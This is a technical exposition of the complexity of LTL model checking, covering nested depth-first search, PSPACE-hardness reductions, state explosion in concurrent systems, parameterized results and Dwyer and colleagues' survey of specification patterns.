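Godefroid and Holzmann (1993), in *On the Verification of Temporal Properties*, say the search takes at most twice the work of an ordinary search for reachable states. Its marks take two bits per node, while Tarjan's algorithm needs one bit and two integers, according to Schwoon and Esparza's *A Note on On-The-Fly Verification Algorithms*. Couvreur's newer component-based algorithm needs one integer per node instead of two and reports an accepting cycle as soon as it has explored all the moves on it. According to *On-the-Fly Emptiness Checks for Generalized Büchi Automata*, Schwoon and Esparza prefer component-based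 search unless the tool stores states by lossy hashing that keeps only a bit or so for each.

A single depth-first search is enough when the automaton is weak, meaning that the states in each strongly connected component are either all accepting or all non-accepting. This works because every cycle in the product then has only accepting nodes or none. The two-state automaton for the lock is weak.

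### On-the-fly search, and a run on the lock

Both procedures need only the successors of a node, so a tool can generate the system and the product on demand, as it can the automaton. This on-the-fly search ends as soon as `check` reports a violation. The nodes that the two procedures are working on at that moment give the counterexample.

In the lock, let the search try the moves of process 2 before those of process 1, and let the automaton move to state 1 whenever it can:

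| Step | Lock | Automaton | What the search does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (I,I) | 0 | process 2 starts trying |
| 2 | (I,T) | 0 | process 2 enters |
| 3 | (I,C) | 0 | a release leads back to step 1, so process 1 starts trying |
| 4 | (T,C) | 0 | process 2 releases the lock, and the automaton moves to state 1 |
| 5 | (T,I) | 1 | process 2 starts trying |
| 6 | (T,T) | 1 | process 2 enters |
| 7 | (T,C) | 1 | the only successor is the node of step 5, which is already blue |

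The node in step 7 is accepting and `search` has finished its successors, so `check` starts there. It passes through the nodes of steps 5 and 6 and returns to the node of step 7, which is a violation. The search has generated 7 of the 13 nodes. Schwoon and Esparza's version would stop slightly earlier, because it detects in step 7 that the move back to step 5 closes an accepting cycle.

The saving depends on the order in which the search tries transitions. If it tries process 1 first and keeps the automaton in state 0 first, it generates 12 of the 13 nodes before it finds the same cycle. If the property holds, the search can't stop early. When the formula includes the fairness condition, its automaton has three states, and the product has 18 reachable nodes and no accepting cycle, so the search has to visit all 18.

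Courcoubetis and colleagues hope for a further saving because the product accepts only violations, so it may have fewer reachable nodes than the system has states. This cannot happen for a requirement of the form G φ, unless φ holds on every possible path. The negation is F ¬φ, and any finite beginning of a path can still continue with a violation, so the automaton must be able to follow the system to every reachable state. Both of the lock's requirements have the form G φ.

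Godefroid and Holzmann tried their version of the search on Dekker's algorithm, a classic lock for two processes that has 101 reachable states. They checked whether process 1 enters its critical section whenever it tries to. This property is false in general, because process 1 may stop moving, but true if both processes move infinitely often. Adding this assumption to the formula raised the automaton from 2 states to 16, although 6 would have been enough. The search stored 670 states, counting a state twice if both phases visited it, out of a possible 101 × 16 × 2 = 3,232.

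### The argument from short formulas

Lichtenstein and Pnueli's result answered an objection to linear-time logic. For the branching-time logic CTL, Clarke, Emerson and Sistla had an algorithm linear in both the system and the formula, whereas LTL model checking was already known to be PSPACE-complete. Supporters of branching time counted this as an advantage of CTL. The reply, as Emerson and Lei report it, runs as follows:

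1. The running time grows only as a small polynomial in the size of the system, and in the published version linearly.
2. The exponential factor depends only on the formula.
3. In practice the formula is small, while the system can be very large.
4. So the growth in the system is what matters, and LTL is at least as good as branching-time logic for model checking.

Emerson and Lei were responding to a manuscript of July 1984, whose algorithm they describe as quadratic in the size of the structure. For a structure of size one million, a quadratic factor is 10^12, while a linear factor is 10^6.

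The first two premises are theorems. The third is an empirical claim, which these papers base on experience. Godefroid and Holzmann write that most formulas are short and rarely show the worst-case behaviour, but they give no figures. A short formula can also have a large automaton, such as the 1,024-state automaton for F p1 ∧ … ∧ F p10. For a system with 100 million states, replacing a two-state automaton with this one raises the limit on the product from 200 million nodes to about 100 billion. At a million nodes per second, the longest possible search would go from about three minutes to more than a day.

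To conclude that LTL model checking is practical, we also need a premise about the system, because a running time linear in a very large number is still very long. The third premise, that systems are large, makes this problem worse. The argument is stronger as a comparison with CTL model checking, which also takes time linear in the state graph. A graph too large for LTL is therefore generally too large for CTL as well.

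A pilot project at AT&T, where Holzmann's laboratory was based, gave early evidence that the method could work at an industrial scale. Godefroid and Holzmann report that from 1990 to 1992 four people wrote hundreds of temporal formulas for a telephone switch's software and ran 10,000 checks, which uncovered hundreds of design errors.

### Emerson and Lei's reply

Emerson and Lei accepted the bound for LTL and showed that an LTL model checker can also handle the branching-time logic CTL* with essentially no increase in complexity. CTL* contains both LTL and CTL. It allows any LTL formula after "on some path" (E) or "on all paths" (A), and these quantifiers can be nested.

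Their method evaluates a CTL* formula from the innermost quantifier outward. For example, the formula A G E F c1 requires that from every reachable state, process 1 gets the lock on some continuation, which LTL cannot express. The tool first finds the states with a path that satisfies F c1, which in the lock are all eight states, and labels them with a new proposition r. It then checks the LTL formula G r. The tool calls the LTL checker once for each quantifier, on a piece of the formula. The pieces together are about as long as the whole formula, so the total of their exponential running times is of the same order as the time for one LTL formula of that length.

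Emerson and Lei conclude that nobody needs to restrict themselves to linear-time logic. They think the real choice is which linear-time formulas to allow after a path quantifier, where a small change can greatly affect the complexity. Checking whether some path contains each of n events at least once, E(F p1 ∧ … ∧ F pn), is NP-hard, but checking whether some path contains each of them infinitely often, E(G F p1 ∧ … ∧ G F pn), takes linear time, because it is enough to find a reachable strongly connected component that contains all n events.

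## Why the problem is PSPACE-complete

Sistla and Clarke proved in their 1985 paper *The Complexity of Propositional Linear Temporal Logics* that LTL model checking is PSPACE-complete. They proved the same for satisfiability, the question of whether some infinite word satisfies a given formula. As Demri and Schnoebelen restate the theorem, satisfiability and existential model checking are PSPACE-complete for formulas with F and X and for formulas with U, but NP-complete for formulas whose only temporal operator is F.

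### Finding a violation with little memory

Nested depth-first search marks every product node it visits, so its memory can grow exponentially with the formula. An algorithm that may guess can do without the marks. It walks through the product of the system and the automaton for the negated requirement, and stores little more than its current position:

1. It guesses an initial node.
2. It guesses a next node, checks that both the system and the automaton allow the move, and overwrites the current node with the new one. It repeats this step as often as it likes.
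3. At some accepting node it guesses that the node lies on a cycle, and stores a copy of it.
4. It continues to move, and if it returns to the stored node, it reports a violation.

A counter ensures that the algorithm stops. If the product has a reachable accepting cycle, it also has a lasso whose stem and loop are each no longer than the number of product nodes, so the algorithm can stop after that many steps in either part. *Complexity of LTL Model Checking* (Katoen, 2019) gives bounds for a version that works with atoms. The stem needs at most |S| · 2^c steps, where |S| is the number of system states and c is the size of the closure. The loop may be longer by a factor of the formula's size, because it has to fulfil every until.

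The algorithm never writes down the automaton, which could take exponential space. An automaton state consists of an atom and a copy number. RWTH Aachen's lecture slides *Complexity and correctness* represent an atom by one bit per subformula. The rules for X and U compare only the bits of two consecutive atoms, so the algorithm can check each move as it makes it.

For a system with 2^20 states (about a million) and a negated requirement with 30 distinct subformulas, a product node takes 55 bits. The system state uses 20 of these, the atom 30 and the copy number 5. The current node, the next node, the stored node and a 56-bit counter together take 221 bits, or 28 bytes, plus a few pointers into the input, even though the automaton could have 32 billion states.

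Savitch's theorem turns the guessing algorithm into an ordinary one. To find out whether node u can reach node v within 2^k moves, the ordinary algorithm tries every node w as a midpoint. It checks whether u can reach w within 2^(k−1) moves and then, reusing the same memory, whether w can reach v within 2^(k−1) moves. Each level of this recursion stores one midpoint and one bit that records which half it is checking. In the example, 55 levels of 56 bits take 385 bytes.

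This proves that the problem is in PSPACE, but the algorithm is impractical because it may need 2^3080 steps. The search from the previous section takes time proportional to the size of the product, but it must store the nodes it visits. Even for reachability in a directed graph, no known algorithm runs in time polynomial in the size of the graph while using as little memory as the PSPACE algorithm.

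The slides from ENS Paris-Saclay give the bound as memory polynomial in |φ| + log |M|. The bound covers both the universal and the existential question.

### Hardness with F alone

The simplest hardness proof starts from 3SAT, the standard NP-complete problem. An instance of 3SAT is a list of clauses, each of which joins three literals (variables or their negations) by "or". The problem is to decide whether some choice of truth values satisfies all the clauses. Sistla and Clarke translate an instance into a system and a formula such that some path of the system satisfies the formula exactly when the instance has a solution.

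The system is a chain in which a path chooses a value for one variable after another. For three variables it looks like this:

```
    p1      p2      p3
   /  \    /  \    /  \
s0      s1      s2      s3
   \  /    \  /    \  /
    q1      q2      q3
```

All moves go from left to right, and s3 has a move to itself. The states p1, p2 and p3 carry the propositions of the same name, and so do q1, q2 and q3. A path that goes through p1 makes the variable x1 true, and a path that goes through q1 makes it false. Since every path visits exactly one of the two, F p1 holds exactly when x1 is true, and F q1 exactly when x1 is false. The translation replaces each literal accordingly:

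| Clause | Conjunct of the LTL formula |
|---|---|
| x1 or not x2 or x3 | F p1 ∨ F q2 ∨ F p3 |
| not x1 or x2 or x3 | F q1 ∨ F p2 ∨ F p3 |
| not x1 or not x2 or not x3 | F q1 ∨ F q2 ∨ F q3 |

The path through p1, p2 and q3 satisfies all three conjuncts, so setting x1 and x2 true and x3 false solves the instance. The path through p1, q2 and q3 violates the conjunct in the second row. Each of the three clauses excludes a different path out of the eight, and the other five give solutions.

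With n variables and m clauses, the chain has 3n + 1 states and 4n + 1 moves, and the formula has size 9m − 1. In the example, these numbers are 10, 13 and 26. The translation is therefore short and easy to compute, so existential model checking is NP-hard. In the universal version, the requirement is the negation of the formula. The system satisfies it exactly when the instance has no solution, so the universal problem is coNP-hard.

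Using a separate proposition for each variable is convenient but unnecessary. Demri and Schnoebelen label the same kind of chain with only two propositions, one for "true" and one for "false", and use nested F operators to find the i-th variable by its position.

The slides from RWTH Aachen use a different NP-complete problem, whether a directed graph has a path that visits every node exactly once. They turn the graph into a transition system, add a state where a finished path can stay forever, and use the formula that joins

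F v ∧ G(v → X G ¬v)

for all nodes v. This requires the path to reach each node and never to return to it.

### Describing a Turing machine

With X available, a formula can describe the whole computation of a machine. Let M be a deterministic Turing machine that decides some problem in PSPACE and uses at most P tape cells on a given input, where P is polynomial in the length of the input. A configuration of M records the symbol in each cell, the position of the head and the internal state. One can write it as a row of P entries, one for each cell, where the entry for the cell under the head also records the internal state.

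The reduction in the RWTH slides uses a system with markers numbered 0 to P and, between markers i − 1 and i, one state for every possible content of cell i. A path goes from marker 0 through a state for cell 1 to marker 1, then through a state for cell 2, and so on to marker P, from which it returns to marker 0. Each round takes 2P + 1 moves and produces one row of cell contents.

The system allows any row to follow any other, so most of its paths are nonsense. The formula selects the one path that records the machine's actual computation on the input. The slides use four conjuncts, but three kinds are enough:

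- **Start.** The contents in the first round are those of the initial configuration. The formula X(c1 ∧ XX(c2 ∧ XX(c3 ∧ …))) expresses this, where ci is the initial content of cell i.
- **Step.** Each row follows from the previous one. What a cell contains after one step depends only on its own content and those of its two neighbours. For all contents a, b and c that can be next to each other, the formula therefore includes G((a ∧ X²b ∧ X⁴c) → X^(2P+3) d), where d is what the machine's rules put in the middle cell. The cells at the two ends need similar conjuncts of their own.
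- **Acceptance.** F e, where e is the disjunction of all contents with an accepting internal state.

If the machine repeats its last configuration after it halts, some path satisfies the formula exactly when the machine accepts the input. The number of conjuncts for the steps depends on the machine, not the input, and the length of each grows linearly with P. A program can write the system and the formula in polynomial time, so existential model checking is PSPACE-hard. The universal problem is therefore PSPACE-hard too.

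The satisfying path can be very long. A machine with two internal states, three tape symbols and ten cells has nine possible contents per cell, so the system has 101 states and 181 moves. The machine has 2 · 10 · 3^10 = 1,180,980 configurations, and a computation may go through a large share of them. At 21 moves per configuration, a path through all of them would have about 25 million moves. The formula is still short because G applies the same local check at every position.

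### A system with two states

In the reduction from Turing machines, the system grows with the input, although it does little more than list possible tape contents. A fixed two-state system is enough, since the formula can encode the rest of the reduction.

According to *On complexity of propositional Linear-time Temporal Logic with finitely many variables* (2017), Sistla and Clarke reduce Turing machines to model checking and then model checking to satisfiability. The ENS slides show how to encode a system in a formula. For each state s, the encoding adds a proposition that means "the path is now at s". A formula ψ then requires the path to start at an initial state, be at exactly one state at a time with that state's labels, and always move to a successor of its current state. Some path of the system satisfies φ exactly when ψ ∧ φ is satisfiable, and ψ is at most quadratic in the size of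 the system.

Demri and Schnoebelen then reduce the number of propositions to one. They replace each letter of a word over n propositions by a block of 2n + 2 letters over a single proposition p. Writing 1 where p holds and 0 where it does not, each block starts with 11, followed by 01 for each proposition that is true and 00 for each that is false. With three propositions, the letter in which the first and the third are true becomes

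11 01 00 01

The pattern 110 occurs only at the start of a block, so a formula can express that a block begins at a given position. The translation replaces the i-th proposition with X^(2i+1) p and each X with 2n + 2 copies of X, and it restricts F and U to the positions where blocks begin. A further conjunct requires the word to consist of such blocks. The new formula is satisfiable exactly when the original is, and its size is polynomial in the size of the original.

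The last step is model checking on the following system:

| State | Label | Moves to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (initial) | p | 1 and 2 |
| 2 (initial) | none | 1 and 2 |

Every infinite word over p is the label sequence of some path, so a formula over p is satisfiable exactly when some path satisfies it. All paths satisfy the formula exactly when it is true of every word. The formula complexity of LTL model checking is therefore PSPACE-complete, even for a system of explicit size 6.

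Kuhtz and Finkbeiner's *Weak Kripke Structures and LTL* determines for which other graphs the problem is PSPACE-hard. These include every graph in which some strongly connected component contains two distinct cycles, provided the labels distinguish the relevant states. Each time a path returns to a state shared by both cycles, the cycle it takes next can encode one bit. The eight-state lock is such a graph, because its cycles through (I,I), (T,I), (C,I) and through (I,I), (I,T), (I,C) share the state (I,I), and its labels distinguish all eight states. Checking LTL formulas on the lock is therefore PSPACE-hard.

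If no component has two distinct cycles, the problem is in coNP. A path in such a graph is determined by its route and the number of times it goes round each cycle. Once that number exceeds roughly the size of the formula, increasing it does not change whether the formula holds, so a violation has a short certificate. A control program that initialises itself and then repeats one fixed loop has a graph of this kind, and so does the chain used for 3SAT. If the graph is a single path that ends in a loop, the problem is easier still and is in NC, the class of problems that many processors can solve quickly in parallel.

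### Limiting the nesting

Demri and Schnoebelen also ask whether hardness disappears when formulas have low temporal height, the largest number of temporal operators nested inside one another. F p has height 1 and the response property G(t1 → F c1) has height 2. At height 1, existential model checking is in NP whichever operators the formula contains, because each temporal subformula depends on at most one position of the path, and a short path can include all these positions. It is NP-complete if the formula may contain F or U. If X is the only operator, logarithmic memory is enough at any fixed height. At height 2 the problem is PSPACE-complete again if the formula may contain U, even when the left side of every U has no temporal operators. With only F and X it stays NP-complete at any fixed height, because k nested copies of X can move into the system if each state also records the next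 k states. This enlarges a system of size |M| to about |M|^(k+1). It doesn't apply to the formula for the Turing machine, where the depth of the nested X operators grows with the tape. Demri and Schnoebelen conclude that their results do not formally justify the common explanation that LTL model checking works in practice because formulas have low height. An NP-complete problem is already intractable in general, and limiting formulas to height 2 does not reduce the complexity if they may contain U.

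### A lower bound on the exponent

PSPACE-hardness makes a polynomial-time algorithm unlikely, but it does not show that the running time must be exponential in the length of the formula. A running time of |M| · 2^√|φ| would be compatible with PSPACE-hardness. Ruling this out requires a stronger assumption and a reduction that keeps instances small.

The usual assumption is the exponential time hypothesis. In lecture notes from the University of Washington, it is the conjecture that 3SAT with n variables takes time at least 2^(δn) in the worst case, for some constant δ > 0. This conjecture is unproved and stronger than P ≠ NP. According to the notes, if the hypothesis is true, it also holds for instances with at most a constant times n clauses. Gaspers (2017), in *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, explains how to transfer the bound to other problems. If a reduction produces instances of about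 the same size as the 3SAT formula, a subexponential algorithm for the new problem would give one for 3SAT.

For a 3SAT instance with n variables and a number of clauses proportional to n, the reduction to formulas with F produces a chain and an LTL formula whose sizes are both proportional to n. An algorithm that checked LTL formulas in time |M|^O(1) · 2^o(|φ|) would therefore solve 3SAT in time 2^o(n). Under the exponential time hypothesis, no such algorithm exists, even for formulas whose only temporal operator is F and that have no nesting.

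Demri and Schnoebelen also give a reduction from 3SAT that yields a stronger result. It uses formulas with X and a single proposition, replacing the variable xi by X^i p. A path through the two-state system sets the value of xi at position i. If we count distinct subformulas, as Esparza and colleagues do, the copies of X^i p share subformulas, and the formula has size at most 2n + 3m. The system always has size 6. An algorithm with running time f(|M|) · 2^o(|φ|) would therefore contradict the hypothesis, however fast f grows.

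The algorithm of Lichtenstein and Pnueli, which runs in time |M| · 2^O(|φ|), is thus optimal up to the constant in the exponent. The hypothesis does not determine that constant, which can matter a great deal in practice. The bound also applies to the worst formulas of each size, and many others have small automata.

### How this fits with linear time in the system

In all the reductions above, the difficulty comes from the formula. When the formula is fixed, the automaton has a fixed size, so the guessing algorithm needs only enough memory to store a few system states plus a constant number of bits. The program complexity is therefore in NLOGSPACE. It is also NLOGSPACE-hard, because the formula F p can express reachability in a graph. If only the target node is labeled with p and every dead end is given a self-loop, the target is reachable from the start node exactly when some path from the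 start satisfies F p.

The combined problem remains PSPACE-complete because a hard instance may pair a tiny system with a long formula. The previous section gave a time bound of |M| · n · 2^m, where m is the number of temporal subformulas. If m is at most log2 |M|, then 2^m is at most |M|, and the running time is at most n · |M|², which is polynomial in the input. The algorithm can therefore take more than polynomial time only on families of instances where m grows faster than log |M|. With the two-state system, |M| is fixed, so any unbounded growth in m is enough.

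For a system of size one million, log2 |M| is about 20. A requirement with 20 temporal subformulas could still multiply the work by a million in the worst case, so "polynomial" here does not mean that checking takes little work. These figures use the size of the system's explicit graph. If the input is instead a program that generates the graph, the problem is PSPACE-hard even for fixed formulas.

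## State explosion: the system is exponentially larger than its description

State explosion is the exponential growth of a system's state graph with the number of components or variables in its description. Users write the description as a program, a circuit or a list of components, and the tool generates the graph. (A neural network that computes the next state from the current one is also such a description.) *A Parametric Analysis of the State Explosion Problem in Model Checking* (Demri, Laroussinie and Schnoebelen, 2002) notes that people often claim that "model checking is in linear time". The claim refers to time linear in the size of the explicit graph, which can be exponentially larger than the description.

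### Counting the states of the lock

Consider the lock with n processes instead of two. If no process is critical, each one is idle or trying, which gives 2^n states. If one process is critical, there are n choices for it, and each of the other n − 1 processes is idle or trying, which gives n · 2^(n−1) states. The total is

2^n + n · 2^(n−1) = 2^(n−1) · (n + 2)

All of these states are reachable. For example, the system can reach any state in which process 5 is critical if process 5 takes the lock first and then the other processes that are trying in that state start trying.

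The number of moves grows a little faster. When no process is critical, each process has exactly one move, either to start trying or to enter. When one process is critical, it can release the lock, and each idle process can start trying. The total is n(n + 5) · 2^(n−2) moves.

| Processes | States | Moves |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 14 |
| 10 | 6,144 | 38,400 |
| 20 | 11,534,336 | 131,072,000 |
| 30 | about 1.7 × 10^10 | about 2.8 × 10^11 |

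The description grows only linearly with the number of processes. Kupferman and colleagues combine components through shared actions. When an action occurs, every component that has it makes a move with that label, and the others stay where they are. In this style, each process is a component with three states, and the lock is a component with two states, "free" and "taken". Entering the critical section is an action that a process shares with the lock. The description of n processes has 3n + 2 component states, so 92 component states describe a system of thirty processes with 17 billion global states.

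With two bits per process, a state of the thirty-process lock fits in eight bytes, and storing all the states takes about 137 gigabytes. At a million states per second, visiting them takes almost five hours. With forty processes there are about 2.3 × 10^13 states, and a search at the same speed takes 267 days.

Variables have the same effect as components. In *Analysis of Boolean Programs*, Godefroid and Yannakakis study programs whose variables are all true or false. The SLAM project used such programs to check Windows device drivers written in C. If at most m variables are in scope at any point, expanding the program into a graph without variables produces a graph up to 2^m times as large as the program. A variable with any other finite range can be encoded as several Boolean variables. A 32-bit integer needs 32 of them, so it can multiply the size of the graph by 2^32, or about 4.3 billion.

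Suppose the two-process lock also has a 32-bit counter that records how often a process has entered and returns to 0 after its largest value. Every lock state then occurs with every counter value, so the eight states become 8 · 2^32 = 2^35, twice as many as the thirty-process lock has without a counter. Neither mutual exclusion nor the response property mentions the counter, but a tool that simply generates the graph still treats states with different counter values as distinct. A variable that takes only ten values across all runs multiplies the number of states by at most 10, however many bits it has.

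### One long path

The states of the lock multiply because the processes can move in many different orders. A system without any choice can have exponentially many states as well. Harel, Kupferman and Vardi (2002), in *On the Complexity of Verifying Concurrent Transition Systems*, build a binary counter from n components. In their model all components move at the same time, and a component's moves may depend on the current states of the others. Each component of the counter has two states, 0 and 1. Component 1 holds the lowest bit and switches at every step. Every other component switches exactly when all the components below it are in state 1. With three components the system goes through

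000, 001, 010, 011, 100, 101, 110, 111

and then starts again at 000.

Component i reads the states of i − 1 others, so the length of this description grows quadratically with n. Harel and colleagues also give a version whose length is linear in n. In that version, each component has four states, which record its bit and a carry bit, and it reads only the state of the component directly below it.

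The graph is a single cycle of 2^n states. If the proposition "top" holds when the highest bit is 1, G ¬top fails only after 2^(n−1) moves. For n = 64, a simulation that makes a billion moves per second needs 292 years to reach the violation. A nested depth-first search would have to follow the same path.

This limit applies to algorithms that explore the graph one state at a time. Anyone who recognises the system as a counter can predict the violation without simulating it. Complexity theory addresses whether every algorithm must perform poorly on some short descriptions.

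### A fixed formula is enough for hardness

For a fixed formula, the guessing algorithm needs memory proportional to the logarithm of the graph's size. If the input is a set of components, the graph can be exponentially larger than its description, but the logarithm of its size is only about as large as the description. Harel and colleagues bound the size of the graph by 2^O(|S|), where |S| is the total size of the components. The algorithm generates successors from the description as needed, so it runs in memory polynomial in the description's size.

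With the thirty-process lock and the two-state automaton for the negated response property, a product node takes 61 bits. Three nodes and a counter fit in 31 bytes, whereas storing every state takes 137 gigabytes.

Cheng (1995) proves this upper bound in *Complexity Results for Model Checking* for a general class that he calls compact systems. Roughly, these are descriptions whose states and moves a machine can generate in polynomial memory. One example is a Petri net, a diagram in which moves shift tokens between places. A Petri net with n places that can each hold at most K tokens has up to (K + 1)^n states.

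The upper bound cannot be improved to a smaller class such as NLOGSPACE, or to P unless P = PSPACE. In 1977 Dexter Kozen proved that deciding whether several finite automata accept a common word is PSPACE-complete. One can treat the automata as components that move together on each letter and ask whether some path reaches a state in which all of them accept. The formula needs one proposition per automaton, so it grows with the system. Kupferman and colleagues and Harel and colleagues instead give a direct proof with one component for each cell of a Turing machine's tape.

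Take a deterministic machine that uses at most P cells, and let component i represent cell i. Its state is the symbol in the cell, together with the machine's internal state if the head is on that cell. At each step:

- If the head is on cell i, component i replaces its symbol as the machine's rule requires. It drops the internal state if the head moves away.
- If the head is on a neighbouring cell and is about to move to cell i, component i keeps its symbol and adds the new internal state.
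- Otherwise component i doesn't change.

For example, suppose that a machine in state q replaces every 0 with 1 and moves right, and that it accepts when it reaches the end marker #. On a tape with three cells, the components go through these states:

| Step | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | q, 0 | 0 | # |
| 1 | 1 | q, 0 | # |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | q, # |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | accept, # |

Every reachable state of the whole system is a configuration of the machine, and every move is one step of its computation. We attach a proposition "accept" to all component states with an accepting internal state, and a global state carries the proposition if one of its components does. If the machine repeats its last configuration after it halts, the system has exactly one infinite path, and this path satisfies

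G ¬accept

exactly when the machine never accepts. The formula has size 3 for every machine and every tape length. (Kupferman and colleagues give each cell its own proposition, so their formula has one disjunct per cell. Harel and colleagues need no formula, because their system gets stuck if the machine rejects, and the question is only whether it has an infinite run.)

Here the components carry out the computation themselves, whereas the hardness proof for explicit graphs needed a long formula to pick out the correct computation. For the machine with two internal states, three symbols and ten cells, ten components with nine states each can together have up to 1,180,980 reachable states.

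The program complexity of LTL model checking is therefore PSPACE-complete for concurrent systems, a result that Harel and colleagues credit to Vardi and Wolper's 1994 paper and to Kupferman and colleagues. On explicit graphs it is only NLOGSPACE-complete, so measuring the system by its description makes the problem provably harder. Harel and colleagues conclude that model checking a concurrent program cannot avoid state explosion. This conclusion depends on the unproved assumption that P differs from PSPACE, and it concerns the worst case. The lock is not a hard instance, and many tools explore only part of such a graph or store it in compressed form. But *The size of BDDs and other data structures* proves that neither binary decision diagrams, a common way of storing large sets of states, nor any other data structure that lets a tool check a state in polynomial time can compress every system.

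### Few components do not help

PSPACE-hardness requires an unbounded number of components. With k components of total size n, the graph has size O(n^k), which is polynomial for every fixed k. Demri and colleagues ask whether the problem is also fixed-parameter tractable in k, meaning solvable in time polynomial in n with an exponent that does not depend on k.

Parameterized complexity, a theory developed by Rod Downey and Michael Fellows, treats one part of the input as a parameter k that is usually small. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if some algorithm solves it in time f(k) · n^c, where the exponent c does not depend on k and f may be exponential or worse. If k is the number of components and there are ten, doubling the size of every component multiplies a running time of n^10 by 1,024, but a running time of 2^10 · n^2 by only 4.

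Deciding whether a graph has a cycle of length k is fixed-parameter tractable, but deciding whether it has k nodes that are all connected to each other apparently is not. Both problems are NP-complete when k is part of the input, so ordinary complexity theory does not distinguish them.

LTL model checking on an explicit graph is fixed-parameter tractable in the length of the formula, because it can be solved in time |M| · 2^O(|φ|). This is a precise version of the claim that short formulas make the problem practical.

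Suppose the input is a list of components, and the parameter is the number of components together with the length of the formula. The problem is then as hard as deciding whether a nondeterministic Turing machine accepts using at most k tape cells. The reduction from the machine problem resembles the one with one component per cell. It uses k components for the contents of the cells, one for the machine's internal state and one for the position of the head. They move together on labels of the form "the machine applies rule t while the head is on cell i". This gives k + 2 components, so a small parameter stays small. In the other direction, a machine can simulate k components by storing each component's current state in its own tape cell.

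Demri and colleagues conclude that no algorithm runs in time f(k) · n^c unless Downey and Fellows's hierarchy of complexity classes collapses, which most researchers think unlikely. The result still holds if only two components move at each step, or if every component is deterministic. It also holds for formulas built only from propositions, X and "or". These formulas can describe only a few steps from the start and cannot express reachability, but checking whether some path satisfies one is still as hard as finding k nodes in a graph that are all connected to each other.

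The best general bound therefore seems to have k in the exponent of n. A system of only five components with 1,000 states each can have 10^15 states.

### When a short description costs nothing extra

A description can be exponentially shorter than the graph without making the problem much harder. In *Model Checking of Hierarchical State Machines*, Alur and Yannakakis study systems made of procedures that call one another without recursion and have no variables. If there are twenty procedures and each one except the last calls the next one twice, replacing every call with a copy of the procedure produces 2^19 = 524,288 copies of the last one. Their algorithm avoids this copying, and its running time for linear-time requirements is polynomial in the length of the description. It can do this because a procedure without variables behaves the same way wherever it is called from, so it only needs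 to be analyzed once.

Variables remove this advantage, because a procedure may then behave differently for every combination of values its caller passes. According to Godefroid and Yannakakis, the problem becomes PSPACE-complete for a fixed formula. If procedures may also call themselves, it is complete for EXPTIME, the class of problems solvable in exponential time. The problem then provably requires exponential time in the worst case, without any assumption such as P ≠ PSPACE.

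Godefroid and Yannakakis also find that the complexity depends on how much information procedures exchange. If the number of global, input and output variables grows at most logarithmically with the program's size, checking recursive programs is back in PSPACE, even if each procedure has many variables of its own. If the program is also deterministic and has neither loops nor recursion, checking a fixed formula takes only polynomial time.

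The following table gives the complexity of LTL model checking according to what is fixed and how the user describes the system:

| Description of the system | Formula fixed | System fixed | Neither fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit graph | NLOGSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Procedures without variables or recursion | P-complete | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Parallel components or Boolean variables | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |

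In the last row, all three measures agree. The argument that LTL model checking is easy in the system and hard only in the formula depends on the first row, where the graph has already been generated. To compare how the system and the formula affect the complexity for a concurrent program, we need to look at the exponents.

### Comparing the exponents

Let b be the number of state bits, meaning that the system has 2^b reachable states. The automaton for the negated requirement has at most 2^(c·|φ|) states, where |φ| is the number of distinct subformulas and c is at most 2. The number of product nodes is then at most

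2^b · 2^(c·|φ|) = 2^(b + c·|φ|)

Cheng proves a bound of the same form on the length of a counterexample in a compact system. If some path violates the requirement, then there is a violating path whose stem has length at most 2^|φ| times an exponential in the size of the description, and whose loop has length at most |φ| times that bound.

The time bound is exponential in the system's description as well as in the formula. Adding one bit to the state of either the system or the automaton doubles the bound, so the formula contributes the larger factor only if its automaton has more bits of state than the system.

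For the thirty-process lock, b is exactly 34, since 2^29 · 32 = 2^34. The automaton for the negated response property has two states, so it adds one bit. Simplifying this formula could at best halve the search, while removing ten processes would make the search about 1,500 times smaller.

If the formula also includes a strong fairness condition for each of the thirty processes, it contributes about as many bits as the system, because an automaton for these conditions needs at least 2^30 states. Lichtenstein and Pnueli remove nearly all of the formula's bits by moving the conditions out of the formula and into the test on strongly connected components.

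For a small system, the formula can easily contribute more bits of state than the system does. Suppose one process chooses among 32 jobs at every step, and its state records only the current job. The system has 32 states, or 5 bits. The requirement is that at least one job never runs. Its negation is F p1 ∧ … ∧ F p32, where pi means that job i is running, and the smallest automaton for it has 2^32 states. This formula has size 95, and its automaton adds 32 bits, as many as a single 32-bit variable in a program.

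We can also move these bits from the formula to the system. Suppose we add 32 Boolean variables to the process, where variable i records whether job i has ever run. The negated requirement becomes "eventually all 32 variables are true", which needs an automaton with only two states. The system's state now takes about 32 more bits, however, so the total is about the same as before. A formula's automaton can therefore be small because the model already stores information that the automaton would otherwise have to store.

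Programs usually have far more than 32 bits of memory. A program with one kilobyte of variables has 8,192 bits and up to 2^8192 states. If all of these states are reachable, a formula needs at least 4,096 distinct subformulas for its automaton to match that exponent, even if the automaton is as large as the construction from atoms allows.

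## How long temporal specifications are in practice

The argument from short formulas assumes that specifications are short in practice, but the papers that introduced the algorithms gave no measurements to support this. The best evidence comes from a survey published in 1999, when engineers outside the research groups that built model checkers were beginning to use them.

### A survey of 555 specifications

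Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett had drawn up a catalogue of patterns to help engineers who find temporal logic hard to write. Each pattern gives a template for a common kind of requirement in LTL and several other languages. For *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification* (1999), they checked whether the catalogue covered what people write in practice by collecting all the specifications they could find. They took these from verification papers, from researchers who answered requests sent directly or through mailing lists, and from student projects in Dwyer's course. They gathered 555 specifications from at least 35 sources, in areas such as communication protocols, avionics, databases and user interfaces.

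They compared each specification with the patterns by hand. They accepted logically equivalent formulas and known variants as matches, though most matches were direct instances of a template. About ten formulas were clearly wrong, and they classified these by the writer's intention where it was plain. In total, 511 specifications (92%) matched a pattern, and three patterns (response, universality and absence) covered 80% of the sample.

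Each pattern also has a scope, the part of the execution in which it has to hold. The scope is the whole execution in about 80% of the sample. These are the five most common patterns with that scope:

| Pattern | Specifications | LTL formula | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response: s follows every p | 241 | G(p → F s) | 5 |
| Universality: p always holds | 110 | G p | 2 |
| Absence: p never holds | 41 | G ¬p | 3 |
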